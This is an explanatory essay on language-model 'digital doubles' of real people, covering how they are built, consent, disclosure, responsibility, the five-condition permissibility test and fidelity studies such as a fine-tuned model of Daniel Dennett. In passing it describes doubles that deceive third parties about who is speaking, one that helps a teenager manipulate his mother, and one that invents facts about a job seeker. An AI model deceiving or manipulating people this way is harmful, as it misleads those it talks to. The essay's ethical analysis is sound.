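# Language models as digital doubles of real people: consent, impersonation, deception and accountability

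## What a digital double is, how it is built and whom it affects

A digital double is a language model system set up to write, speak or act as a particular real person. Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who spent a year travelling for work, made one of herself for her 15-year-old son. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) reports that she uploaded screenshots of their texts, along with documents on her values and the family's rules, and encouraged him to ask the chatbot for advice. Among other things, he asked it how to persuade his mother to let him spend time at a Chicago coffee shop. The chatbot helped him, starting from the fact that she values new experiences. Baldeo at first felt that she had been manipulated with her own reasoning. She later decided that her son's use of the chatbot was clever, though it wasn't what she had built it for.

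Baldeo is the original here, the person the double represents, and her son is a third party, someone who deals with the double. Outside families, busy executives, consultants and professors also have doubles speak on their behalf, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026).

### What counts as a double

Two philosophers define a digital double as a partial digital recreation of a real person that is at least semi-autonomous. They also proposed a five-condition test for when making one is permissible.

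A digital double is partial because it reproduces only some of a person's attributes, such as a way of writing or of weighing decisions. Which attributes it reproduces depends on the material used to build it. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a double of their study's lead author. Early versions that drew only on his WhatsApp messages, which were with family, were polite and reserved, while one that drew only on his Tinder messages flirted aggressively.

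"Semi-autonomous" means that the system produces new words or actions without a human directing each one. This excludes recordings and video-game avatars that a player fully controls. It also excludes most deepfakes, because someone prepares the fake clip in advance, whereas a double responds to what the other person says. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction but acknowledges that it is a matter of degree, since a deepfake that could hold a conversation would be a kind of double. Autonomy also makes it hard to take responsibility for what a double says, because the person it imitates may never have seen the words sent in their name.

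"Recreation" is a stronger word than "simulation" because it implies that the system is meant to work as the person's equivalent in at least some settings. "Real people" excludes invented characters. A tutoring chatbot with a made-up name may have learned from the writing of thousands of teachers, but it represents none of them. A chatbot that imitates one particular teaching assistant is a double, and it puts her reputation, privacy and possibly her job at risk.

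Digital doubles are also called "digital duplicates", "AI clones" and "mimetic models", and companies often call them "digital twins". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) object to the term "digital twin" in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*. In engineering, a digital twin is a virtual model of a physical system that is kept up to date by a continuous stream of data. A car's dashboard fits that definition, but an exact 3D model of the car doesn't if it is static. A grieving relative may well confuse a "twin" with the person it imitates, a mistake engineers don't make with a model of a turbine.

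Annoni and colleagues consider what "twin" could mean when the subject is a person. It might mean that the system produces output that people who know the person would recognise as that person's. It might mean that the system is a single coherent agent with access to what the person knows and remembers or, most demandingly, that it has conscious experience like the person's. They argue that current systems achieve none of these. Their argument is weakest on output, because it relies on one experiment with a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and newer models could do better. It is stronger on memory and coherence, because even a large archive records only a small part of a life. Other critics object that "twin" claims too little, since a twin is a different individual and these systems aim to simulate the person themselves. "Double" avoids most of this dispute, because an actor's double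 takes the actor's place in certain shots and nobody infers that the two share a mind.

A double also differs from a personalised agent, an AI agent that acts for a user according to their preferences but does not try to sound or reason like them. Wellyanto and colleagues contrast a tool customised for you with a system that replicates you. McIlroy-Young and colleagues treat personalisation as roughly the reverse of what a double does, since a personalised model uses information about a person to respond well to that person, while a double uses it to respond to everybody else in that person's place. An assistant that avoids booking early flights because its user dislikes them is a personalised agent, while one that declines a colleague's invitation in the user's own style is a double. A single product could do both, so whether it is acting as a double depends on the task. Personalised agents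 still raise some of the same problems, because an agent can commit its user to a purchase without imitating anyone.

### Three ways of building one

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Instructions at the start of a conversation then set the role it plays. A general-purpose model does not answer as a particular private individual by default, so the operator (whoever sets up and deploys the double) has to make it do so. Builders have three common ways of doing this and often combine them.

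The simplest way to build a digital double is to describe the person in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it replies. The description may be a page of instructions and a short biography, or something much longer. Earlier research doubles used two hours of interview transcripts or a person's raw answers to a 500-question survey, according to Wellyanto and colleagues. For their own double, the lead author spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography, took a 120-item personality test and described his own writing habits. If the person described holds the prompt, they have a good deal of control, because they can read and edit its plain language and the next reply will draw on the new version. They have no such control if someone else writes the biography from public sources and keeps the prompt, and they may never find out that it exists.

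Retrieval adds an archive of things the person has written or said, such as emails, chat logs or articles. Each time a message arrives, the software searches the archive for the passages closest in meaning to the conversation so far and adds them to the prompt. The archive behind the lead author's double held 434,085 messages from 4,637 conversations on six platforms from 2013 to 2024. Retrieved messages took up about 25,000 of the 31,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in each prompt, and the autobiography took up about 3,300.

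Retrieval leaves the model unchanged, so whoever holds the archive can delete any or all of the messages the double draws on. Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed their archive when the study closed, and the underlying model is obsolete, so nobody can run that double again. But an archive of correspondence also contains other people's messages. The lead author had sent only 38.9 per cent of the messages in this one, and it covered 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly consented to its use.

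Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the person's own text. It adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions come closer to what the person wrote, and the model picks up the person's tone, style and preferences. Fine-tuning needs a lot of writing, but Annoni and colleagues point out that personal datasets are often sparse or fragmentary. Where they have gaps, the model relies on what it learned from other people's text.

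Training a model on a person's text gives that person the least control. The text leaves diffuse traces across the model's parameters, so deleting a paragraph from the source file does not remove it from the model. The dependable way to withdraw the text is to discard the trained model or retrain without it. The double also stays as it was on the day training ended, which is why Annoni and colleagues speak of a frozen snapshot of a person who goes on changing. A retrieval archive reduces this problem because new messages can be added, but old opinions stay there until somebody removes them.

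### Who is involved

*Mimetic Models*, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues published in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, was an early attempt to set out who has a stake in such systems. It defines a mimetic model as an algorithm that learns from one individual's data and simulates that individual's behaviour in new situations. Its most concrete examples included chess engines that researchers had trained to play like specific human players. The paper describes four roles: the target, whom the model simulates; the creator, who builds it; the operator, who uses it; and the interactor, who talks to it, competes against it or watches it.

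The target is the original, and the interactor is the third party. The creator and operator are often the same party, so "operator" can cover both. Doubles that run on a company's model and use private correspondence involve two more parties, which the 2022 scheme does not list separately. The provider is the company that supplies the model or platform. In the Wellyanto study, this was Google, whose services indexed the lead author's messages, with identifying details removed, and generated the replies. A correspondent is a person whose messages to the original are in the double's data.

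One person can fill several of these roles. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes TwinCafe, a platform recently launched by Ashutosh Garg, the chief executive of the talent-management company Eightfold AI. Job seekers upload a résumé, work samples and other documents, and get a link to a double that recruiters can question about past jobs or gaps in employment. The job seeker is both original and operator, the recruiter is the third party, and TwinCafe is the provider. Garg also envisions recruiters sending agents to ask the questions, in which case software would conduct both sides of the first interview.

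An original can also have no role in building or running the double. Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI* (2026) reports that Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive of Uber, heard from a member of his team that some teams had built a "Dara AI" and were using it to practice presenting to him. Those employees are both operators and third parties, while Khosrowshahi is only the original. Baldeo's son, whose texts went into his mother's double, is a correspondent as well as a third party.

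A double can also harm people who hold none of these roles. Wellyanto and colleagues give a family member's address and a friend's sexual history as examples of what private conversations contain. The people these details describe may never have written a message in the archive or exchanged a word with the double.

### Doubles as a means and as an end

*Mimetic Models* sorts the uses of a double by whether it is a means or an end. As a means, it prepares someone for an encounter with the real person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagined a job applicant who practises dozens of times against a model of the interviewer, and Uber's staff later did something similar with their slides. Such rehearsal does not necessarily harm the person being modelled. Khosrowshahi gets better presentations, and an interviewer may be glad of an applicant who knows what to cover. In chess, however, a player who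 learns about an opponent's weaknesses puts that opponent at a disadvantage.

The paper's concern, even in the friendlier cases, is a loss of symmetry. To find out what moves another person, people usually have to reveal something of themselves, and they rarely get a second chance. With a double, they can try any number of times in private without those risks. Baldeo built her double as an end in itself, to stand in for her, but her son used it as a means to another end.

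When a double is used as an end, it takes the original's place in the exchange. The paper's example is an online course that offers a model of each teaching assistant, so that students can pick the style of help they prefer. A rude model may make students think worse of the assistant it copies, and a good one may lead the course to stop needing her. The risk to her reputation can grow with the double's fidelity, which is how closely it matches what she would really say or do. People discount the lapses of a crude imitation as they would a caricature's, but they may treat the lapses of an accurate one as evidence about her.

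The authors treat doubles that people make of themselves as a separate case. They argue that consent and privacy matter less because the original is in charge, while disclosure (telling third parties that they are dealing with a double) matters more. A double can answer far more email than its original has time for, but a thank-you note may mean less to its recipient if the sender spent no effort on it. Even a labelled double can mislead, for instance if its operator has made it more polite than the original without saying so. The point about consent holds only for the original's own data. The lead author of the Wellyanto study controlled his double throughout, but that did not give him the consent of his 2,949 correspondents.

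### Four questions for each case

Many of these scenarios were hypothetical in 2022. The argument that has lasted is that many of the problems remain even when everyone knows which agents are doubles and whom they represent. A label is therefore not enough to make a double acceptable, and four questions need separate answers in each case:

- Did the original consent?
- Does the double impersonate anyone, by speaking as a real person without that person's authority?
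- Does it deceive the third parties about whom they are dealing with?
- Who answers for what it does?

Whether the person copied has consented doesn't determine whether a double deceives the people who talk to it. The lead author agreed to his own double, but the friends who chatted with it learned only afterwards that one of the players was a machine, a deception that the study's ethics protocol allowed. Uber's employees were unlikely to be deceived by a double that their own teams had built, but Khosrowshahi, who says he heard about it from a colleague, doesn't mention being asked first.

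Correspondents complicate consent because the person being copied cannot give it for them. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023) argue in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* that people communicate best when they can tell who is speaking and in what circumstances, and when they can rely on their words staying within the setting they were meant for. An undisclosed double breaks the first condition for third parties, who cannot tell who is speaking. A double built on private messages breaks the second for correspondents by carrying their words into a setting they did not choose, even if every third party knows exactly what it is.

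Responsibility is hard to assign even when the original has agreed to everything. Suppose a job seeker's double invents a reason for a career break. The recruiter may hold the job seeker to that reason, although the provider's software produced it. McIlroy-Young and colleagues say that a self-made double's actions directly affect the original's reputation and liability for harm. That is reasonable when the original chose to deploy the double. When employees or strangers run it, the original's reputation may still suffer for words they neither wrote nor allowed, and the case for holding the operator or the provider to account is much stronger.

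## When making a double is permissible: a five-condition test and its critics

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed the five-condition test in 2024. They call it a "minimally viable permissibility principle", after the "minimally viable product" of software development, because they wanted a principle that most people could accept in most contexts, whatever moral theory they hold. Under the principle, making and using a double is permissible in any context where:

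- the person it copies has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
- it does at least some minimal good;
- third parties know that they are dealing with a double;
- someone has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks of harm;
- there is no reason to think that the real person needs to be present.

A double that meets all five conditions may still be a bad idea, because the principle covers only whether making one is permissible.

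One of Danaher and Nyholm's examples is a good test case: a professor cannot tutor every student around the clock, but a double could. *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025) describes a similar double that already exists. LuFlot is a text-based agent built on the writings of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and his students and followers can ask it questions.

In a hypothetical case, a statistics professor builds a double from her lecture notes to tutor her students at night. She tests it for two weeks before the students use it, and she can switch it off. Every session opens with a notice that the tutor is a double. It runs on the university's servers, answers only questions about the course and has no part in marking. She reads a sample of the conversations each week and keeps her usual office hours. This double meets all five conditions, and changing one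 fact at a time shows what each condition adds.

### Consent that continues

Danaher and Nyholm hold that a person's memories, beliefs and ways of thinking partly make up who that person is. Someone who copies them without permission therefore takes part of who the person is, as well as data. Consent also gives some protection against identity theft and misrepresentation.

For consent to be informed, the original must know who is copying them and why. The original should also be able to see the double or talk to it before third parties do, and to veto its release. Consent must be ongoing, so the original can withdraw it at any time, and the operator must ask again before changing the double's form or use. Suppose the university, without asking the professor, moves her double to a summer school for paying outsiders. The software and the lecture notes are the same, but she agreed only to let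 the double tutor her own students, so the consent condition fails.

Medicine and research already have procedures for obtaining informed consent, though people may disagree about what counts as a new use. Danaher and Nyholm worry more about the software industry, where people routinely agree to terms they have not read.

People may also be unable to know what they are agreeing to, because a preview shows only a small sample of what a double will eventually say. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) applies the test to doubles of Holocaust survivors and, citing *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025), questions whether informed consent is possible at all when the output is so unpredictable. This doubt seems excessive for the night tutor. Patients consent to surgery without knowing how it will turn out, and the professor can know which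 topics her double covers and roughly how often it makes mistakes. The doubt is stronger for a double that will discuss anything with anyone.

### Private doubles and the boss on the dartboard

Nobody needs their boss's permission to throw darts at his picture on their bedroom door, so one might object that they shouldn't need it to make a private double of him for the same purpose. Danaher and Nyholm reply that the double is unlikely to stay private, that recreating how someone functions is a different kind of act from defacing a picture, and that making a double requires more personal data.

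But a double that is just a short prompt needs little data and may never leave its author's laptop. The objection to a private double then rests on the claim that recreating a person is different in kind, which Danaher and Nyholm don't develop much further.

Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, offers a fuller account. Surveillance lets someone observe a person, and profiling lets them infer the person's traits. A simulation offers what Young calls relational access: a responsive stand-in that the user can question, befriend or insult, while the real person is absent and has no say. Young's examples come from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In one, an engineer becomes attached to a simulation of a scientist, Leah Brahms, and later meets the real Brahms with expectations she did nothing to create. This is a better argument than one based on the risk of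 a leak, because the simulation affects how he treats her even before she finds out.

Young proposes a presumptive right not to be simulated, rather than an absolute ban. This would allow Uber employees who rehearse with a double of their chief executive to be judged more leniently than someone who makes a double of a former partner, a case that Kozlovski and Makhortykh raise. It does not settle how much a person's control over their identity should count when the double never affects them.

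### Consent after death

Danaher and Nyholm's general rule is that people should make a double of a dead person only if that person consented while alive. If there was no consent, they would still protect the dead person for a limited time, because they assume that people keep some interest in how others use their identity after death and that this interest weakens over the years. They model the period on copyright, which typically lasts about 70 years after an author dies, but they do not insist on that length. They allow for possible exceptions during the period, such as a research double of a well-known politician. After it ends, anyone may make the double. They think that making a double of John Stuart Mill that argued for tyranny would then show a lack of ethical sensitivity but would probably not be seriously wrong.

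The comparison with copyright shows that a protection can reasonably lapse, but not when this one should or who should decide until then. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask whether relatives or the archive that holds a survivor's testimony could consent on the survivor's behalf, and what should happen if relatives used a double to promote a cause the dead person opposed.

Their main example is Eva Kor, who survived medical experiments at Auschwitz and later publicly forgave the Nazis, which other survivors disputed. In 2016 she recorded an interview for *Dimensions in Testimony*, a project that matches visitors' questions to recorded answers. When it has no suitable clip, visitors see her ask them to rephrase the question or say that she has no comment. A generative double could instead give her supposed view of the Rwandan genocide, although forgiving the Nazis did not commit her to forgiving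 anyone else. Under Danaher and Nyholm's rule on new uses, her agreement to the recording would not cover that double, and Kor, who died in 2019, can no longer consent to it.

Lawmakers may set different limits. Chi Onwurah MP's *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, a proposal for a UK bill that she planned to introduce in September 2026, would ban digital twins made without explicit consent. But it lists deceased people as a possible exemption, which could remove protection from the recently dead, the group Danaher and Nyholm would protect most. According to the proposal, Tennessee's ELVIS Act instead passes rights in a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness to their heirs.

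### Value and disclosure

The value condition is easy to meet. Making a double of yourself and chatting with it for amusement is enough. The condition excludes gratuitous and purely harmful uses, such as tormenting or manipulating people. The value must also be one that others could endorse, so a fraudster's profit does not count. The night tutor passes if it helps a handful of students with their homework. It would fail if the professor set it only to ridicule students who asked for help, even if she enjoyed the results.

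Kozlovski and Makhortykh think the value condition may set too low a bar, given the environmental damage from AI and the working conditions of the people who prepare its data. For survivors' doubles, they would ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Danaher and Nyholm intend the value and mitigation conditions together to ensure that the benefits do. This answers the objection, but the value condition then excludes very little by itself.

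Disclosure matters partly because people tend to trust other people. Danaher and Nyholm imagine a doctor's double that tells a patient they have cancer and should put their affairs in order. The patient will probably take this more seriously if they believe the doctor is speaking. Even someone who trusts software more than doctors needs to know which one is giving the diagnosis. Many people also think an exchange with a machine is worth less than one with a person, and disclosure lets them choose which to have.

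A notice at the start and regular reminders would usually be enough to meet the transparency condition. If the professor removes the notice, the condition fails, because a student who writes at 2 a.m. may believe that she is awake and has read their work. Danaher and Nyholm also consider people who talk to doubles of themselves. Someone with dementia might not understand that the double is separate from them, and Danaher and Nyholm would not allow its use in that case.

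A student who knows that a tutor is a double may still not know which of its answers come from the professor. If it says a topic will not be in the exam, that could be her decision or the model's guess. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that a survivor's double use "I" only for the survivor's actual testimony and introduce everything else with a disclaimer. The tutor could do the same with the professor's notes, although the conversation would feel less natural.

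### Why mitigation is the hardest condition

Few people dispute that those who make doubles should try to prevent harm, but it is hard to decide which risks count, how far to reduce them and who has to do it. Identity theft is a concrete risk, but nobody knows whether people would gradually come to value individuality less, or how to prevent that. By default, Danaher and Nyholm give the job to whoever has the most control over the double's effects, which may be the operator or the provider. Sometimes they would give it to whoever benefits most or can best afford it, such as an employer. They also expect responsibility gaps, in which a double causes harm and nobody is clearly answerable for it.

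Danaher and Nyholm consider mitigation the hardest condition to meet because digital copies are difficult to contain. Someone could at least confine a biological copy of a person to one place, but a digital double is easy to copy and move into new settings, as happened with music once people could share it as files. They say that they are not qualified to judge whether security measures or "kill switches" could make the risk acceptable. In his 2024 summary on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher writes that the risks are significant and hard to mitigate appropriately.

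The music comparison fits doubles that people can download better than doubles that run on a controlled server. If the professor's students reach her tutor through a web page and never receive its files, she can withdraw it by shutting down the service. If the university lets them download it, copies may keep answering questions long after she has changed her mind, and the mitigation condition fails. The hosted version still carries some risk, because a student could save hundreds of its answers and use them to build an imitation. But that takes more effort than sharing a file, and a student could build much the same imitation from the professor's published lectures. The containment problem is therefore a stronger reason to keep doubles on controlled servers than to think that no double can meet the condition.

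### When the real person must be there

Danaher and Nyholm imagine someone who is too busy to talk to their spouse in the evenings and sends a double to chat instead. The spouse may have a pleasant conversation, but much of its value was supposed to come from the partner's attention. Disclosure does not help here, because a spouse who knows they are talking to a double may be more hurt than one who does not.

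People can meet this condition by not using doubles in such settings, but they will disagree about which settings those are. Danaher and Nyholm note that paying someone to mourn at a parent's funeral seems disrespectful in some cultures and respectful in others, such as ancient Rome and modern Taiwan. People could also become more accepting of doubles as they get used to them, or less accepting as they notice the harms, as happened with phones in schools.

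The night tutor passes the test while students ask about regression. Suppose one of them writes that her father has died and asks whether she should leave the university. The notice is still on the screen and the answer may be sensible, but there is good reason to think she needs a person who can take responsibility for her, so the double should put her in touch with someone. Less dramatic cases are harder. Danaher and Nyholm mention a student who wants to speak to the real teacher when the teacher thinks a double will do, and their principle does not determine whose view should prevail.

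Sometimes the real person is not available. Kozlovski and Makhortykh acknowledge the view that only a witness can give testimony, but they point out that soon no Holocaust survivors will be alive. A double will then be an alternative to books and recordings, and the question will be whether it meets proper historical and ethical standards.

### Enough, but not required

Danaher and Nyholm propose that making and using a double is permissible if it meets all five conditions. They do not claim that the conditions are necessary, so a double that fails one may still be permissible for some other reason. Suppose the professor dies three weeks before the exam and nobody has asked her what should happen to the tutor. If the department keeps it running until the exam, the consent condition fails, but showing that the department has done wrong would take a further argument about her likely wishes,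 her family's views and the students' needs.

Later writers have tended to overlook this distinction. Fenwick and Jurcys call the conditions "minimum requirements" and write that if a double does not meet them, "duplication should be avoided", which makes every condition necessary. They also rename the fifth condition "contextual integrity", but privacy scholars use that term for whether information flows suit their setting, and a double could meet that standard and still be a poor substitute for a spouse.

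Kozlovski and Makhortykh are more careful. They quote the principle accurately, use it mainly to find problems, and do not treat one failed condition as decisive. But they still write that the principle "requires" informed consent.

Danaher and Nyholm's wording encourages the stricter reading. They write that there "must" be informed consent, and they describe mitigation as the biggest impediment to the permissible use of doubles. Mitigation can be an impediment only if a double normally has to meet that condition. They also suggest reading the principle as a scale, on which a double becomes less permissible the further it falls short of the conditions. The scale is useful for assessing cases, but it is a stronger claim than saying that the five conditions together are enough.

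The five conditions may also not be sufficient. Suppose the professor adds ten years of email with former students to the tutor's archive. She has consented, her current students know what they are talking to, and the tutor is more helpful than before. The former students have not consented, but the consent condition covers only the person copied. The mitigation condition could rule this out, but only if "appropriate" steps include protecting correspondents. Defenders of the principle can answer almost any counterexample by saying that someone failed to mitigate the risk appropriately. This makes the principle hard to refute, but it also gives less guidance.

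### Dennett's case for a ban

Danaher and Nyholm wrote partly in response to Daniel Dennett, who argued in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that governments should outlaw making "counterfeit people" or passing them on, much as they do with counterfeit money. His term covers every artificial system that passes for a person, including chatbots that copy no particular person.

Dennett argued that counterfeit people threaten democracy, which depends on the informed consent of the governed. Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, quotes the central paragraph of his argument. Dennett feared that powerful companies and governments would use counterfeit people to capture attention and exploit fears and anxieties, persuading citizens to accept policies that left them open to further manipulation. Citizens who tried to protect themselves by ignoring everything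 would become passive and ignorant, so neither group would still be governing itself.

Seth revived the argument after the company Tavus announced Griffin, a system that supposedly passes a video Turing test, meaning that people on a call cannot tell it from a human. Seth "cannot think of a single legitimate situation" in which that would be defensible, and expects fraud against older people and a wider loss of trust.

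Danaher and Nyholm reply that the case against all doubles is much weaker if some can meet five demanding conditions in practice. The night tutor example supports their argument. The tutor identifies itself as a double, so it isn't counterfeit in the sense that worried Dennett, and a student who asks it about regression faces no obvious risk of political manipulation. Dennett himself agreed to let researchers make a model of him.

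But a few harmless cases do not defeat an argument for a general ban. A defender of Dennett could accept that the tutor is harmless and still argue that the same tools will produce many undisclosed doubles, which no authority could separate from the harmless ones. Danaher and Nyholm recognise that fear of losing control may be one motive for a ban. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether disclosure rules can work against people who have strong reasons to break them. If they can, a ban sacrifices useful doubles for little gain, but if fraudsters would ignore disclosure rules, they would ignore a ban too.

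### Can consent protect people with little power?

In *Clones in the Machine*, Brooke (2025) criticises cloning people for research, drawing on feminist theories of agency, which hold that relationships and power shape autonomy. In one study Brooke discusses, researchers downloaded the histories of more than 10,000 social media users and simulated how misinformation spread among them. An ethics board decided that explicit consent was unnecessary because the data were public. Brooke objects that a clone also predicts what a person would do next, which goes beyond storing what they posted. Those predictions may be poor, because people express political opinions differently in a private group and a public thread.

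Brooke argues that consent is a continuous negotiation shaped by power, and that a single act of agreement cannot capture it. Brooke proposes remedies including review under the rules for human participants and online dashboards that tell people when researchers use their data, summarise the results and let them withdraw from future studies.

The misinformation study would fail Danaher and Nyholm's consent condition outright, so they would agree with Brooke on that case. Their requirements for a preview, a veto and renewed consent also go some way towards the negotiation that Brooke wants. The critique has more force where someone has formally agreed. If the statistics professor were instead a lecturer on a one-year contract, and the head of department who decides on its renewal asked for the double, she might understand everything about it and still feel unable to refuse. Danaher and Nyholm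 explain what makes consent informed, but say much less about what makes it free. A dashboard would not help her much, because she might be as afraid to withdraw as to refuse. Onwurah's proposal at least adopts the definition in UK data protection law, under which consent must be "freely given" as well as informed.

To strengthen the individual's position, Fenwick and Jurcys want people to own the data behind their doubles, with enforceable rights that include excluding others, and want systems to keep that data private unless the person opts in. Jurcys has a commercial interest here, as a co-founder of the personal data company Prifina. Ownership would help the lecturer if the university tried to keep her double after she left. It would do less to help her refuse in the first place, and it doesn't settle who controls an email that two people wrote parts of.

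### Do doubles make people less valuable?

In a separate paper from 2024, Danaher and Nyholm ask whether doubles could make people less valuable by making them less scarce. Instrumental scarcity, in their terms, is a person's inability to serve many purposes at once or to serve them indefinitely. Intrinsic scarcity is the uniqueness of each person's identity and experience, so even an identical twin could not replace them.

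A double can reduce instrumental scarcity by letting the professor, in effect, tutor forty students at once. It doesn't reduce her intrinsic scarcity, because nobody has copied her consciousness, and an hour with the real professor may come to seem more special. Still, each additional copy could add less value than the one before. Fenwick and Jurcys report a related criticism by Miyahara and Shimizu, who argue that the five-condition test overlooks the value that rare talents lose when someone clones them.

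Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, agree that doubles do not affect a person's unique consciousness, but they find the idea of intrinsic scarcity unclear. It sometimes seems to mean that there is only one of each person, and sometimes that each person has their own subjective point of view. They prefer to focus on relational scarcity, the limits that time and attention place on how many relationships a person can maintain and how deep those relationships can be.

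Doubles can increase the number of interactions, which may bring practical benefits such as advice or entertainment. Voinea and colleagues think doubles cannot directly deepen a relationship that is valuable for its own sake, because both partners have to experience such a relationship. If a double replaces someone in a conversation with a close friend, that person misses the conversation and the friend talks only to an imitation. Voinea and colleagues do see an indirect benefit, since a double that handles routine conversations could free its original to spend more time with the people who matter most. They also describe a lonely grandparent abroad who talks to a grandchild's double between video calls, which they think might be better than some alternatives.

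Nyholm (2024) replied to Voinea and colleagues and to another critic, Lundgren, in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*. He says the original question was about the value of particular people "as unique individuals and as scarce resources". On that reading, the two sides are mostly answering different questions. A double could leave the professor's value as an individual unchanged and still weaken her relationships with students who no longer come to her office.

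Whether it does depends on what happens to the time it saves. If she spends her free evenings with her family or sees more students in person, the indirect benefit is real. If the university responds by doubling the size of her class, she may end up knowing fewer of her students than before. The philosophers' distinctions help identify what could be gained or lost, but predicting the outcome requires evidence about how employers and users behave.

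### What a group of experts agreed on

A larger group has since tried to find common ground. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2025) developed their position in *Beyond Deepfakes* through an international meeting of experts in Singapore on 4 and 5 September 2025. The journal version, *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), has 23 authors. They include Nyholm, and also Voinea, Jurcys and Kozlovski, who had each written about his principle or the scarcity question.

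Hurshman and colleagues agree that people should judge doubles as tools for particular contexts, not as a general-purpose technology. Their two-tier framework rests on harm and proportionality, supported by four values: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. Much of this resembles Danaher and Nyholm's five-condition test. Both include transparency, permission is close to consent, and authenticity partly overlaps with the need for real presence. The main difference is that Danaher and Nyholm wrote one principle for every context, while Hurshman and colleagues let the weight of each value vary between areas such as medicine, education, memorials and entertainment.

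The 2025 title used the phrase "an International Ethical Consensus", which the 2026 title changed to "towards an international consensus". The later wording is more accurate because the group agreed on which considerations matter but not on a single ranking of them. Its members could therefore accept the whole framework and still disagree about a particular double. One member might let the statistics department keep running the tutor modelled on its dead professor until the exam because the students need it, while another might want it switched off the same day because she never gave permission.

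## A model of Daniel Dennett made with his consent, and how faithful doubles are

A digital double can express opinions that the person it imitates does not hold, even if that person consented to it. How often this happens depends on the double's fidelity, and researchers' different measures of fidelity can make the same double look impressive or poor. One of the earliest tests used a model of Daniel Dennett, made before he called for a ban on counterfeit people.

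### The Dennett experiment

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on Dennett's works with his permission. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel write in *Limits and risks of GPT-3 applications* that they consulted him while comparing ways to build a "digital replica". He also wrote his own answers to ten philosophical questions, on subjects such as free will and whether a robot could have beliefs. He therefore knew who was copying him and why, which meets much of the consent condition in the five-condition test.

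The researchers asked the model the same ten questions and collected four answers to each, without selecting the best ones. Participants saw Dennett's answer among the four generated answers and tried to identify it. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51 per cent of the time, although the researchers had expected 80 per cent. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48 per cent. Another 98 ordinary research participants, asked which answer came from an "actual human philosopher", scored close to chance.

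These percentages are dated, since GPT-3 is now several generations old, but the test's main limit would remain even with a better model. As Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out, it was not a Turing test. Participants read short, fixed passages and could not ask follow-up questions, so they never saw how the model would defend an answer.

The test also did not measure whether Dennett would have agreed with what the model wrote. Suppose a generated answer has his jokes, favourite terms and impatience with mystery, but concludes that no machine could have beliefs. Dennett would have rejected that conclusion, yet a reader who knows his style might still pick the passage as his. An expert who chooses a generated answer shows only that it looks like something Dennett could have written. Some of the model's actual answers expressed views unlike his.

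The researchers advised against releasing such a model to the public, even with the permission of the person it imitates. This is stricter than the five-condition test, which a released model of Dennett could pass. The stricter advice makes sense if half the experts might not notice the model's mistakes.

### Style, general agreement and single answers

People who call a double faithful may mean that it sounds like the real person, agrees with that person on most subjects, or gives the answer that person would give to the question at hand. A double can do one of these without doing the others.

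A double of a town councillor might write in her dry, clipped manner and match her opinion on eight transport questions out of ten, perhaps because most people in her party hold the same opinions. But if she opposes most new roads and supports one particular bypass, the double could still oppose the bypass. A resident who asked only about the bypass would then get the wrong answer in a style he recognises as hers, and he could not tell from the wording that it was wrong.

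The Dennett experiment tested whether the model's answers could pass as his. To test how well doubles match their originals, either in general or on single answers, researchers instead have to ask both the same questions and compare each double's answers with those of its original.

### What a correlation of 0.20 means

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, did this on a large scale. They started with people who had already spent an average of 145 minutes answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. To make each double, the researchers put one person's answers into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then gave the same people and their doubles identical questions in 19 new studies. They pre-registered the studies, which means they recorded their plans before collecting the data. The studies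 involved 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a certain article or to apply for a certain job.

The average correlation between the doubles' answers and the originals' answers was 0.197. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean that they had no such relationship. If 100 people split evenly on a yes-or-no question and their doubles did too, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that 60 doubles gave the same answer as their originals. Tossing a coin for each person would match about 50.

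The researchers also measured accuracy, meaning how close each double's answer was to the real person's on the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the double answers 6, the double is off by a sixth of the range and scores 0.833. The doubles averaged 0.748, while random answers scored 0.629. GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and political party. Adding hundreds of the person's answers therefore barely improved accuracy, although it raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197.

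Peng and colleagues explain how one measure can improve without the other. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Doubles that use only demographic facts answer 3 for both, so each is one point out. Doubles that use the full set of answers might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point out for each person but puts the two in the right order. Such doubles could be of some use to a company that wants to know which customers are more likely to buy something, but much less to someone who needs to know what one customer thinks.

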